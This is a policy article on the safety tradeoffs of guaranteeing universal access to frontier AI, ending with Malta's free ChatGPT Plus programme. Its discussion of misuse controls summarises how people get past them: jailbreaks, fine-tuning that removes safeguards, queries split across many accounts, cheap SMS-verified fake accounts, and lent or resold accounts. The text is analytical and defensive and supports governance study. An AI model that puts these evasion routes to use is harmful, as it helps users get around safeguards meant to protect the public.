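# Safety tradeoffs of guaranteeing universal public access to frontier AI models

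## Universal access and the controls that limit misuse

Universal access to AI is the idea that everyone in a population, such as the residents of a country, should be able to use a capable AI system. Some governments and companies now offer or propose it, as a free service, a personal share of computing power or a state-run model. The idea borrows from older universal service policies, under which everyone could get a telephone line at an affordable price. AI carries a much greater risk of misuse than a telephone line, because a system that helps a pupil with algebra may also help someone break into a hospital's network. Developers try to prevent such misuse with controls, many of which depend on knowing who a user is, monitoring what the user does, or releasing a new system to a few people first. A guarantee of access can conflict with these controls, and the severity of the conflict depends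 on what exactly the guarantor has promised and which control is involved.

### Models, weights and hosted access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines the term more narrowly, as a highly capable model that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by allowing a non-expert to design and make a new chemical weapon. The definition uses "could" because a developer has to choose precautions before anyone knows what a new model can do.

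The danger in the weapons example depends on what researchers call uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. A model that explains a synthesis may help an amateur a great deal but a trained chemist only a little. Uplift also depends on what other tools are available. If anyone can already download an equally strong model for free, guaranteeing universal access to a similar one adds little danger.

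A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Most people instead have hosted access, where the model stays on the provider's computers and users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) describes seven levels between a fully closed model and a fully open one, and concludes that the risk of malicious use rises as models become more open. That conclusion rests partly on a working group's judgement and less on measurement. The paper also recounts how Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers case by case in February 2023, and how the weights were on the open internet a week after the company began taking requests.

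All the controls described below work best while the provider keeps the model's weights, and some work only then. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways of governing models in use and found that fine-tuning, which is further training by someone who can change the model, removes the safeguards inside it. Safeguards on the provider's own platform can survive fine-tuning.

### Five promises in one guarantee

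The position paper *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) splits every decision about access into three parts: which aspect of the model people get (its outputs, code or weights), what style of use the developer permits (asking questions, inspecting or fine-tuning), and which group gets it. A universal guarantee specifies only the group, so everyone could get a chat window and nothing more.

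Kembery and colleagues described drawbacks to both loose and tight access. Loose access can make a model easier to jailbreak (trick into answers it should refuse). It can also put copies into circulation that nobody can recall, and leave the developer unaware of who is using them and for what. Tight access prevents good uses, concentrates power in a few hands and slows safety research. The researchers did not weigh these drawbacks against each other because, in their view, the data to do so hardly exist. They asked developers and public institutes to test each style of access separately, and companies to publish the conditions under which they would widen or withdraw access. They also suggested that governments consider how to help people who lose access. That suggestion matters more when a state has guaranteed access, because withdrawing a model after a safety scare would then break a promise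 rather than just annoy a company's customers.

For a service aimed at everyone, the terms on which people get in need a finer division. A guarantee can contain up to five promises:

- Price: the service costs nothing, or little enough that nobody goes without.
- Eligibility: the provider turns away no member of the population.
- Identity: nobody has to prove who they are.
- Amount of use: each person gets a stated quantity, or as much as they like.
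- Strength of model: the public gets the best model available, or something close to it.

A policy can keep some of these promises without keeping the others. A town hall could offer a free public terminal that anyone may use without giving a name, but limit sessions to half an hour and provide only a two-year-old model. This would keep the promises on price, eligibility and identity, but not those on usage and model strength. A government that bought every citizen a subscription to a leading chatbot, but required them to use the national login, would keep the promises on price and strength but not the one on identity. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, can be used without a name or a quota, but only by people who own or rent a computer big enough to run it.

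Some of the promises also conflict with each other even apart from safety. A service for residents has to check residence, and one that gives each person a fixed monthly allowance has to stop people from collecting it twice. Programmes therefore often adopt some form of identity check for budget and fairness reasons, and safety controls can then use the same check.

### What each control requires

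Providers limit misuse of hosted models mainly through six controls, which differ a good deal in how much the provider needs to learn about the user.

| Control | What the provider needs | Promise under strain |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The text of the request | Strength, on a few subjects |
| Output filters | The text of the answer, often of the request too | Strength, on a few subjects |
| Usage monitoring | The text, and a link between one user's requests | Identity, if that means having no account at all |
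| Account bans | An account; for a lasting ban, a tie to the person | Eligibility; identity, if the ban is to last |
| Know-your-customer checks | A name and proof of it, sometimes a purpose | Identity; eligibility, for people without papers |
| Staged deployment | Nothing if all wait alike; group membership if some go first | Strength, for a time |

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as a recipe for nerve gas, no matter who makes them. An output filter is a separate program that checks answers and blocks harmful ones before they reach the user. Both work as well on an anonymous public terminal as on a paid account, so they are the easiest controls for a universal programme to adopt. But a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner who type the same sentence get the same reply, so any line the developer draws will be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Determined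 users also get round these controls, through jailbreaks or fine-tuning. Kembery and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most leading models were easy to jailbreak with text alone, though they thought later models might be more resistant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework, covering the chipmaker Nvidia's NeMo software, that restricts fine-tuning partly because customers could use it to make a model refuse less often.

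Usage monitoring is the review of prompts, answers and account behaviour, by software or staff, for patterns that no single request shows. A question about how hospital networks route their traffic is innocent on its own, but may be suspicious as the fortieth in a series that began with a list of stolen passwords. To detect the series, the provider must be able to link the forty questions to the same user, which it can do through an account under a made-up name. A service can therefore monitor usage without asking for proof of identity, but not without keeping accounts or logs.

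The more serious objection to monitoring is privacy. Ansari notes that checking each query affects users' privacy in a way that checking a company's training run does not. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether it would be legally or commercially feasible for cloud companies to monitor content on the necessary scale. That doubt is weaker for a firm hosting its own chatbot, because every prompt already passes through its computers. It may be stronger when the provider is a government, because the state would then be reading what its citizens ask.

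A provider can close an account without knowing who holds it, but to keep that person from returning, it needs an identifier they can't easily replace, such as a passport or a bank card. Paid services already have a weak form of identification because every subscription leaves a payment record. A free service lacks this unless it adds another kind of check, so a promise of free access can weaken bans even when nobody has promised anonymity. Bans also contradict a promise that everyone is eligible, so a guarantor has to decide whether misuse forfeits the right to the service, for how long, and who hears appeals.

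A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies a customer's identity, and sometimes their purpose, before or during service. Proposals differ on who should face one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would require identity checks, logging and revocable access for the most capable systems, so that the provider could trace each use to an accountable party, while keeping less capable systems broadly open. The framework that covers NeMo reserves KYC for users "with high output needs", alongside request caps and time quotas. A guarantee of universal access could offer a good deal without crossing either threshold, since an older model would fall below one set by capability and thirty messages a day would fall below one set by volume. The guarantee conflicts most with KYC when it promises the strongest model, in quantity, to people who need not identify themselves. Even then, an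 anonymous credential, which digitally proves a fact such as residence without revealing the holder's name, might reduce the conflict.

Staged deployment means releasing a model to small groups first and to wider groups later, as evidence on its risks comes in. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on AI for cyber defence, describes early access ranging from open trials for all security developers to a highly selective list of those who serve the highest-priority sectors. A selective list requires applicants to prove their identity and employer, and companies already run such verified tiers for models with strong hacking skills. Stages can also differ in the form of access. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) would publish research papers first, then open an API, and release the weights later still. A guarantee of "a model no more than a year behind the best" allows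 staging, provided that the later stages do arrive, but a guarantee of "the best model on the day of its release" does not.

Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of the twenty mechanisms in Ansari's review, but these fifteen are ready only for cases where the provider cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. Ansari also lists an attack in which a single user spreads queries over many accounts. Its success depends largely on how much an account costs.

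### The price of a new account

Identity checks make it more expensive to replace the accounts that monitoring catches, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose monitoring catches half of all misusing accounts each month. Someone who wants to keep one such account running indefinitely must then replace half an account a month on average. If a new account costs $5, they pay $2.50 a month. If each account instead requires a new identity that costs $200, they pay $100 a month. For someone running a hundred accounts at once, the monthly cost rises from $250 to $10,000.

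The monthly cost is the share of misusing accounts caught multiplied by the price of a replacement, so raising one does little while the other stays low. If monitoring caught every misusing account every month, the cost would rise only from $2.50 to $5. To raise it to $100 with $5 accounts, the provider would have to close twenty of them a month.

Real prices for getting past a weak check are lower still in some countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports what vendors charge to get a fake account through the text-message check that many platforms use at sign-up. Over the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where the researchers attribute the high price to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules. The data cover social media and commercial platforms in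 general, so they indicate the price of passing a phone check, not the price of an AI account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service succeeded 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Even the Japanese price, nineteen times the American one, is far below $200, so a provider that wanted the deterrent in the second half of the calculation would need a much stricter check than a registered phone number.

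The calculation leaves out many factors, including account theft. Someone who gets an honest user's password can use that person's verified identity, and any ban for misuse falls on the honest user. A universal programme could make this worse, because it may open accounts for many people who never log in and would not notice an intruder.

It also ignores harm done before detection. If the provider detects 50% of misusing accounts each month, such an account lasts two months on average, and one in four survives the first two. Spammers and fraudsters need that time and have to keep paying for it. Someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions may need only a single evening, and even $200 may not deter them. To stop that person, the provider has to rely on refusals and filters, or not offer the model at all.

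Other omissions have the opposite effect. Providers can make it harder for banned users to return, without asking for anyone's name, by linking accounts through devices and network addresses. A real name also exposes a user to prosecution, which may deter more people than the $100 does. The calculation also leaves out the harm to honest users whom monitoring wrongly flags. Losing a $5 account is a nuisance, but a ban tied to their passport permanently shuts them out of a service they had been promised.

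### Where the controls came from

Staged deployment of language models goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that the company would withhold the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, for fear that people would use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI published a much smaller version instead. In May it released a version with 345 million weights and shared two larger ones with partners in AI and security. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that the time between releases was meant for studying risks and benefits.

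About nine months after the announcement, OpenAI published the full weights, partly because of research done in the meantime. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so releasing the largest model seemed to add little risk. Another group of partners had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted it could not know of every threat. By then, others had released larger models. The delay limited public access fairly little, since anyone could use the small versions without giving a name and everyone got the full model within the year, but OpenAI could not withdraw the weights once it had published them.

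The researcher Toby Shevlane later coined the term "structured access" for a different approach, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through an interface that limits what they can do. Today's hosted chatbots work this way, which allows developers to monitor use and ban users.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify any customer buying enough computing power to train a leading model. They suggested starting at the level of GPT-4, which they estimated cost about $50 million to train. The customer would supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and main owners, and an outline of its purpose. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they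 could use their invoices to identify customers nearing the threshold, without looking at anyone's data. Egan and Heim acknowledged that stated purposes are hard to verify. They also expected some customers to split a large job into pieces below the threshold, as bank customers had done to avoid reports on large transactions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a customer refused by one provider can spread the work across several providers or countries.

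Egan and Heim's proposal did not cover people who chat with a model, because a footnote excluded the computing power that runs finished models. Their two main reassurances were that the burden would be light because only a handful of companies would cross the threshold, and that privacy would survive because nobody would need to see content. Neither would apply to a check on every chatbot user in a country. Ansari points to a related practical difference. Cloud customers who train models are large and commit to long jobs, whereas requests to a finished model are small, numerous and often come from other software.

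In January 2024 the US Commerce Department took up part of the idea, proposing that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers (text reproduced in Justia, 2024). Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposed identity check had no minimum purchase and did not cover American customers. A March 2025 copy of the entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, 2024). Ansari's table of existing rules lists one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, number 14110, as revoked.

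Export law has since brought back checks on buyers of computing power. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* summarises a 2026 licensing policy for chip exports to China, which requires the recipient to use know-your-customer procedures to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely. In November 2026 the Commerce Department went further by requiring exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

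These rules still deal with large customers. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, could reach further. It passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 and was waiting for a Senate vote in July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Senate's text covers only rented computing infrastructure, but the House's appears to cover online software as well. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, points out that this broader coverage could give the Commerce Department clear authority over foreigners' access to American AI models themselves.

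## Proposals for shares of compute and a public AI service

The best-known proposal to give everyone a share of AI came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In May 2024 he told the All-In podcast that "universal basic compute" might one day serve people better than a universal basic income, a regular cash payment with few or no conditions. Each person would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute" (a model that did not yet exist) and could use it, resell it or donate it to someone doing cancer research. TechSpot noted that Altman gave no further details.

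It is unclear what the slice consists of. A share of compute (computing power) could mean time on a set of chips. Its holder could then run any open-weight model, including one modified to no longer refuse requests, and the owner of the chips might see only how long they ran. A share could also mean an allowance of answers from a hosted model, which the provider could still filter and monitor. Altman's mention of a particular model suggests the second meaning.

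### From compute to company shares

Altman returned to the idea in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", but thought that relentlessly cutting the price of AI might work as well. By his estimate, the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, a fixed allowance of today's model that costs a provider $10 a month would cost $1 a month after one year and ten cents after two, but guaranteeing access to the newest model would still be expensive. Altman also accepted that there would be trade-offs between safety and individual empowerment, but wanted to lean towards empowerment because the other likely path he saw was authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance.

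Altman put numbers on a version of the idea in an interview with the comedian Theo Von, which Fortune (2025) covered that July. In his example, the world's AI systems produce 20 quintillion tokens a year (a token is a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word). Of these, 12 quintillion would be sold on the market, and the world's 8 billion people would share the other 8 quintillion equally, to use, sell or pool. Altman said each person would get a trillion tokens, but Moneywise pointed out that the correct figure is a billion.

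OpenAI's policy staff have promised less. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Lehane (2025), the company's head of policy, set out a "Right to AI" but specified that it "does not mean unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". Everyone would get free, useful tools that improve over time. This includes the promises on price and eligibility but lets the company restrict its strongest models. OpenAI returned to the right in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of ideas it describes as early and exploratory. According to The Decoder, the paper puts access to AI on a par with literacy or electricity. Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* interprets it as offering universal access to ordinary AI, with narrow controls on the most capable systems.

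OpenAI's leaders have also set a larger goal. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) proposed giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", an AI system with roughly human-level ability in many fields, and wrote that people should be able to use AI as much as they need. That would add promises about how much AI people can use and how capable it is. But about six weeks earlier, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) had warned of periods in which OpenAI might have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Because the company reserves the right to cut back, its goal is not a guarantee. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) asks governments both to widen affordable access and to expand "trusted access" to AI tools for cyber defence. These requests are compatible if the affordable service can leave out some of what trusted access includes.

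By then Altman was talking more about ownership than use. Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* reports that he no longer believes in universal basic income as much as he once did and prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". OpenAI's April paper had already proposed a Public Wealth Fund for every citizen, including "those not invested in financial markets", as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

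American politicians took up the idea within weeks. In June 2026 President Trump was planning to discuss public stakes with AI companies, although no legal mechanism for them existed (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, which his office announced in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, and a seven-person commission would represent the public's interest in them (Fortune, 2026). Sanders expects a 5% dividend to pay for yearly cheques of $1,000. On a $7 trillion fund, that dividend would be $350 billion, which would cover a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans.

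Altman's counter-offer was smaller. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that he had floated a 5% stake in each leading AI company. In October, its rival Anthropic independently committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval, with the board able to add a further 2% each time the company's value rises by half (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The fund might make direct payments to specific populations. The initial 5% would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion at the valuations of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion that Diamandis (2026), in *You’re Going to Own a Piece of AI*, cites from press reports.

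### A right to use AI and a right to income from it

Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (2024) reported Altman's remark that the holder of a slice would "own like part of the productivity". The remark conflates a right to use AI with a right to income from it. People with a right to use AI can send requests to a model, some of which may be harmful, while people with a right to income receive only money. A citizen who gets a dividend from OpenAI's profits is no better able to write malware than before, so a wealth fund of any size would require no change to the controls on misuse.

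A public fund that owns shares in AI companies may affect safety by giving the government a reason to regulate them less. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post on Altman's offer, makes this argument and notes that the Trump administration has backed the chipmaker Intel since acquiring a tenth of it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation. The incentive grows with the stake. If delaying a release reduced a company's value by $10 billion, a fund with a 5% stake would lose $500 million and one with a 50% stake would lose $5 billion. But an owner of half the company could also demand the delay. The blog post also concedes that governments often regulate what they profit from, as when Britain promoted electric cars while collecting taxes on fossil fuels, or when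 states restrict the cigarettes they tax.

The income also would not necessarily reach people harmed by AI. Income from the US government's existing shareholdings goes into general funds with no predefined use, and an article in Fortune (2026) found no rule that would direct money from AI stakes to people who lose jobs or wages.

### The resale problem

A share that people can resell is both kinds of right, because the holder gets income and somebody else gets the use. Suppose a million people each hold 100,000 tokens a day and 1% of them sell. One buyer can then gather a billion tokens a day from 10,000 sellers, enough for roughly 750 million words, without being the registered user of any of those shares. Under Altman's later figure of a billion tokens a year per person, or about 2.7 million a day, 365 sellers could supply the same amount.

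The 1% is a guess. American food benefits offer a rough comparison, because recipients are not allowed to sell them but some do. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that between 2012 and 2014 recipients sold about 1.5% of benefits by value for cash. Most families who receive food benefits need the food, whereas a universal AI programme would give tokens to many people who never use a chatbot, so the share sold could well be higher.

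The harm from resale depends on how the tokens are transferred. If the provider moves them into the buyer's own account, it sees a single customer using a billion tokens a day and can ask who that is. If the sellers instead share their passwords, or run a small program that forwards the buyer's requests, the provider sees 10,000 residents who each use a normal amount. The buyer never crosses a volume threshold for identity checks, such as the one in the framework for Nvidia's NeMo software. Monitoring also gets harder, because forty questions that together reveal a planned break-in may arrive from forty accounts. When the provider catches one of those accounts, it bans a seller who may have no idea what the buyer was doing.

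Account lending also makes a verified identity cheaper to obtain. In the earlier calculation, a new identity cost $200, which made it expensive to replace accounts that monitoring had caught. But a resident with no interest in AI might lend a verified account for $5 a month and hardly notice its loss. Making everyone eligible guarantees that there will be such residents.

People with lawful plans can buy tokens from any AI company, so a grey market would mostly attract those who want a discount or need to hide. Resale adds little to the danger from someone who seeks one set of dangerous instructions, since a single account is enough for that. It matters more for bulk misuse such as fraud, spam or automated searches for software flaws. If Altman is right about falling prices, tokens from a two-year-old model will be hardly worth reselling. The problem is therefore worst for a programme that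 hands out generous shares of the newest model.

The simplest remedy is to make the share non-transferable. Providers can enforce this imperfectly by limiting how many devices use an account at once and by requiring holders to log in again periodically with their original credential. Some lending would continue, but sellers would risk losing their allowance, and the provider could act against lending without proving what the buyer did. However, people with no use for AI would get nothing from their share, and the rule would also prohibit Altman's gift to the cancer researcher. Allowing donations would be no safer than allowing sales, because donations can concentrate tokens just as much and a fraudster could invent a cancer charity to collect them.

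An official exchange could keep both options open. People could sell or give away tokens only through the exchange, which would check each recipient's identity and move the tokens into the recipient's own account, where they would count towards any volume threshold. It seems essential that the seller's privileges do not transfer with the tokens, so that a hospital security engineer who sells an allowance does not pass on access to a verified tier for hacking tools. It also seems essential to make selling easy, because people who can sell legally for a fair price have less reason to lend out a password. The exchange would still probably move AI use from poor people to rich companies, leaving the sellers with a small income instead of guaranteed access.

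A cash dividend works if the main goal is to provide an income. Weeks prefers cash because nobody can pay rent with compute, and because voters can change a benefit that a legislature controls. In an August 2025 Abacus Data poll that she cites, 32% of Canadians called a basic income guarantee the most effective way to soften AI's impact on jobs. Cash also carries the least risk of misuse among these designs, since recipients who want AI buy it on ordinary terms and face the ordinary controls. But a company can still refuse to serve them or leave the country, so cash does not guarantee access. Among the designs that do guarantee it, the non-transferable allowance looks best unless it is so large that most people would waste it.

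### A public option for AI

Governments could also provide AI themselves as a public option, meaning a good or service offered alongside private ones, like a state university or the post. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, is a leading American advocate of public AI. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, he and Tejas Narechania argued that a few firms dominate chips, cloud computing and models, and that a public alternative should exist alongside rules like those for utilities. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued that public AI would also make government more resilient. They reasoned that a government relying on a few contractors for a vital technology is exposed when their interests diverge from its own, so it should have its own computing facilities, models and expert staff.

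Others put more weight on accountability. In its 2024 white paper, the Public AI Network, a group of researchers and campaigners, defined public AI by public access, public accountability and permanent public goods. *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, published the same year by Harvard's Allen Lab, calls on government to invest in public goods and skilled staff as well as restrain harms.

Concentration, resilience and accountability are mainly reasons to change who controls AI. How a public operator should respond to a user who asks for help with a cyberattack is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the government runs. California's bill SB 1047 would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. Tech Policy Press compares CalCompute with the "Right to AI" that OpenAI later proposed, and notes that OpenAI lobbied the governor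 to veto the bill, which he did. The operator of such a cluster would serve a limited number of known teams and could ask each for its purpose, much as banks do, whereas the operator of a public chatbot would have to serve everyone. If a government instead funds an open-weight model, as Switzerland did with Apertus, people can run it where nobody monitors them.

Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who worked on government supercomputers before moving to industry, has questioned whether the state could build and staff a competitive system as quickly as private companies can. If he is right, a public model would lag behind the frontier. That would weaken the resilience argument but make universal access safer, because an older model adds little to what anyone can already do with private or downloadable ones.

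### When the state is the operator

A private company that reads prompts, refuses requests or closes accounts has to follow ordinary law and its own contracts. A public agency that ran the same chatbot with the same controls would also have to respect the US Constitution's guarantees of free speech, due process and freedom from unreasonable searches, which restrain only government. Courts developed the relevant rules for hospitals, power companies and libraries, so how they would apply to a chatbot is partly guesswork.

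Monitoring changes most, because a government body now reviews the prompts. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), staff at a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed positive results to the police. The Supreme Court held that testing patients without their consent to gather evidence for the police was an unreasonable search. A public chatbot that scanned conversations for crimes and forwarded them to prosecutors would invite the same objection, especially as people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. A federal service would face a second obstacle, because its logs would contain many political and religious questions. The Privacy Act of 1974 stops federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person concerned authorises it or the record falls within authorised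 law enforcement.

The government could reasonably reply that users consent to monitoring when they accept the terms, and that they can go to a private service if they object. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the Supreme Court let New York stop a mother's welfare payments after she refused a caseworker's home visit, so the state may attach some scrutiny to a benefit. Police can already obtain private companies' logs through legal process, so a public service would differ only in degree. Congress could narrow the difference by letting the safety team use logs to protect the service but requiring police to get a warrant to see them, except in an emergency. Public libraries have long kept borrowing records confidential for similar reasons. The consent argument is weakest for people who cannot afford a private service, the same people a guarantee is meant to help.

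Some refusals by a public AI service would raise free-speech claims, though probably not the refusals that matter most for safety. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), a public university paid the printing costs of student publications but not those of a Christian magazine, and the Supreme Court ruled that it could not discriminate by viewpoint. A state chatbot that drafted essays for only one side of the abortion debate would be in a similar position, but refusing nerve-gas recipes to everyone would not discriminate by viewpoint. In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Court upheld a law that required libraries to filter obscene images as a condition of federal internet subsidies, partly because adults could ask a librarian to switch the filter off.

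The government might go further and argue that the chatbot's answers are its own speech, and that nobody could challenge a refusal because the government can choose what it says. That argument fits a chatbot that explains tax forms better than one that helps a citizen write a novel. It would also make the state the speaker of everything the model produced, including its mistakes about election candidates. The legal risk is greatest for vague rules against "misinformation" or "extremism", which an official could apply to opponents, and small for narrow rules on weapons and malware.

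A guarantee of access could make it harder to ban users from a public AI service. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private power company cut off a customer, and the Supreme Court held that she had no constitutional right to a hearing because the company was not the state. In *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the supplier belonged to the city, and state law allowed it to cut people off only for cause. The Court held that it had to tell customers how they could dispute their bills before it did so. A guarantee of AI access would give users a similar claim to continued service, and a firmer guarantee would strengthen that claim. Users would have a much weaker claim under a free trial that an agency may end at any time.

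Due process would plausibly allow a chatbot operator to suspend a dangerous account immediately and hold a hearing soon afterwards. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), a case about school suspensions, the Supreme Court allowed schools to do this with pupils who posed a continuing danger. The workload looks manageable too. If a service with 10 million users suspended 0.1% of them each month and spent half an hour on each case, it would need 5,000 hours of review a month, or about thirty full-time staff. Lifetime bans would be harder to defend than suspensions. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off much of social media. However, that law made it a crime to use many private sites, whereas someone banned from a public chatbot could still use private ones.

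Supporters of a public option can fairly answer that these burdens are part of its appeal, since a public operator would have to state its reasons and correct its errors, while private AI companies can ban a customer without a hearing. The main difficulty is keeping detection methods secret, because a court may insist on some explanation, and that could show a suspected attacker exactly which pattern gave the attack away.

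A government cannot escape these duties just by putting the service into a company. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, calls itself a private corporation. But in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government for free-speech purposes, because Congress had created it for public ends and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its board. Privately founded AI companies would probably not meet that test even if the Sanders bill put half their shares under public ownership, and a 5% public stake would be even less likely to meet it.

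A government can more reliably avoid the constitutional limits on a public operator by buying subscriptions from a private company. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school was not a state actor when it dismissed staff, even though public money paid for nearly all of its budget. A government that pays for everyone's chatbot accounts can therefore usually leave monitoring and bans to the vendor without triggering those limits, but users then lose the hearing that a public operator would have owed them. The government loses this protection if its officials start to direct which users the vendor bans.

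## Malta's free ChatGPT Plus

Malta buys its residents subscriptions from private companies. On 16 May 2026 the government and OpenAI announced that anyone who finished a short online course would get a free year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. People can instead choose a year of Microsoft 365 Personal, an office software package that includes Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The programme is called AI for All in English, as is a separate programme in South Korea.

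### From login to subscription

The offer covers citizens and residents aged 14 and over, according to the Government of Malta's press release *Malta first in the world* (2026). They need an e-ID, the electronic identity used to log in to Maltese government services. Foreign residents can get one too. The offer also covers Maltese citizens abroad, according to OpenAI (2026). The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), a state body that oversees new technology, runs the programme and distributes the subscriptions.

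Three days after the launch, Zheng (2026) described the process in *How to Claim One Year of ChatGPT Plus in Malta*. The user watches a video message from a minister, which has no skip button, and logs in with an ID number, a password and a one-time code. The user then agrees to share some e-ID details with the programme and fills in a profile covering nationality, employment and education. The University of Malta wrote the three courses, which run on Coursera and cover the fundamentals of AI, everyday life and learning. After passing an exam for each course and answering a final questionnaire, the user picks a product and receives an activation code at the email address registered with the e-ID. Anyone who picks ChatGPT then activates the offer on ChatGPT's site.

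The government expects the course to take about two hours. A BusinessNow.mt reporter finished it in about one (*I tried Malta’s new AI literacy course*).

Malta's free subscription lasts 12 months from activation, and MDIA has no duty to renew it or pay for a later period, according to the terms in its *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)*. Afterwards people can pay or return to the free version, and they keep their old chats either way, according to Expatax's *Malta Offers Eligible Residents a Free Year of ChatGPT Plus*. They may have to cancel to avoid a bill, because promotional subscriptions renew automatically at the standard rate under the general terms in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Plus promotions and referrals*. The first Maltese subscriptions will run out in May 2027.

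### Take-up and cost

About 6,000 people completed the course in the first 48 hours. After seven weeks, more than 29,000 had started and 15,839 had finished and received a subscription, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). In the latest figures, given in a parliamentary answer on 3 November, the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, said about 50,000 people had applied and about 32,000 had finished. Completions slowed from roughly 2,300 a week in the first seven weeks to about 950 a week since. About 5.6% of Malta's population, which Quartz puts at about 574,250, has completed the course. The minister's totals do not separate ChatGPT from Microsoft subscriptions.

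Neither Malta nor OpenAI has disclosed the price. ChatGPT Plus has a list price of $20 a month, or $240 a year, so 32,000 one-year subscriptions would cost $7.7 million if everyone chose ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) calculated a cost of about $130 million for the whole population, but presumed OpenAI was offering a deep discount or a subsidy.

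In the November answer, Schembri also refused to publish the agreement with OpenAI because he considered it commercially sensitive. He offered to show it in confidence to the opposition member who had asked for it, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Without the text, it is hard to establish more than the price. Any clause on sharing data about users, or on what happens when OpenAI bans a user, would be in the unpublished agreement.

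### What the login checks

MDIA says the e-ID login provides easy access, trust and a personalised learning experience. It does not mention preventing misuse. The programme's rules suggest that, in practice, the login confirms that claimants belong to the eligible population and stops anyone from collecting two subscriptions. It could also enforce the minimum age.

An eligibility check establishes whether someone belongs to a group, such as the residents of Malta, while a misuse screen assesses whether that person is likely to do harm, using evidence such as their employer, stated purpose or past conduct. A resident of Malta who has just served a sentence for online fraud can pass the eligibility check, but an Italian security researcher on holiday there can't. AI companies ask about purpose or employer before granting access to some models with strong hacking capabilities, but none of the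 steps Zheng describes resembles this kind of screening.

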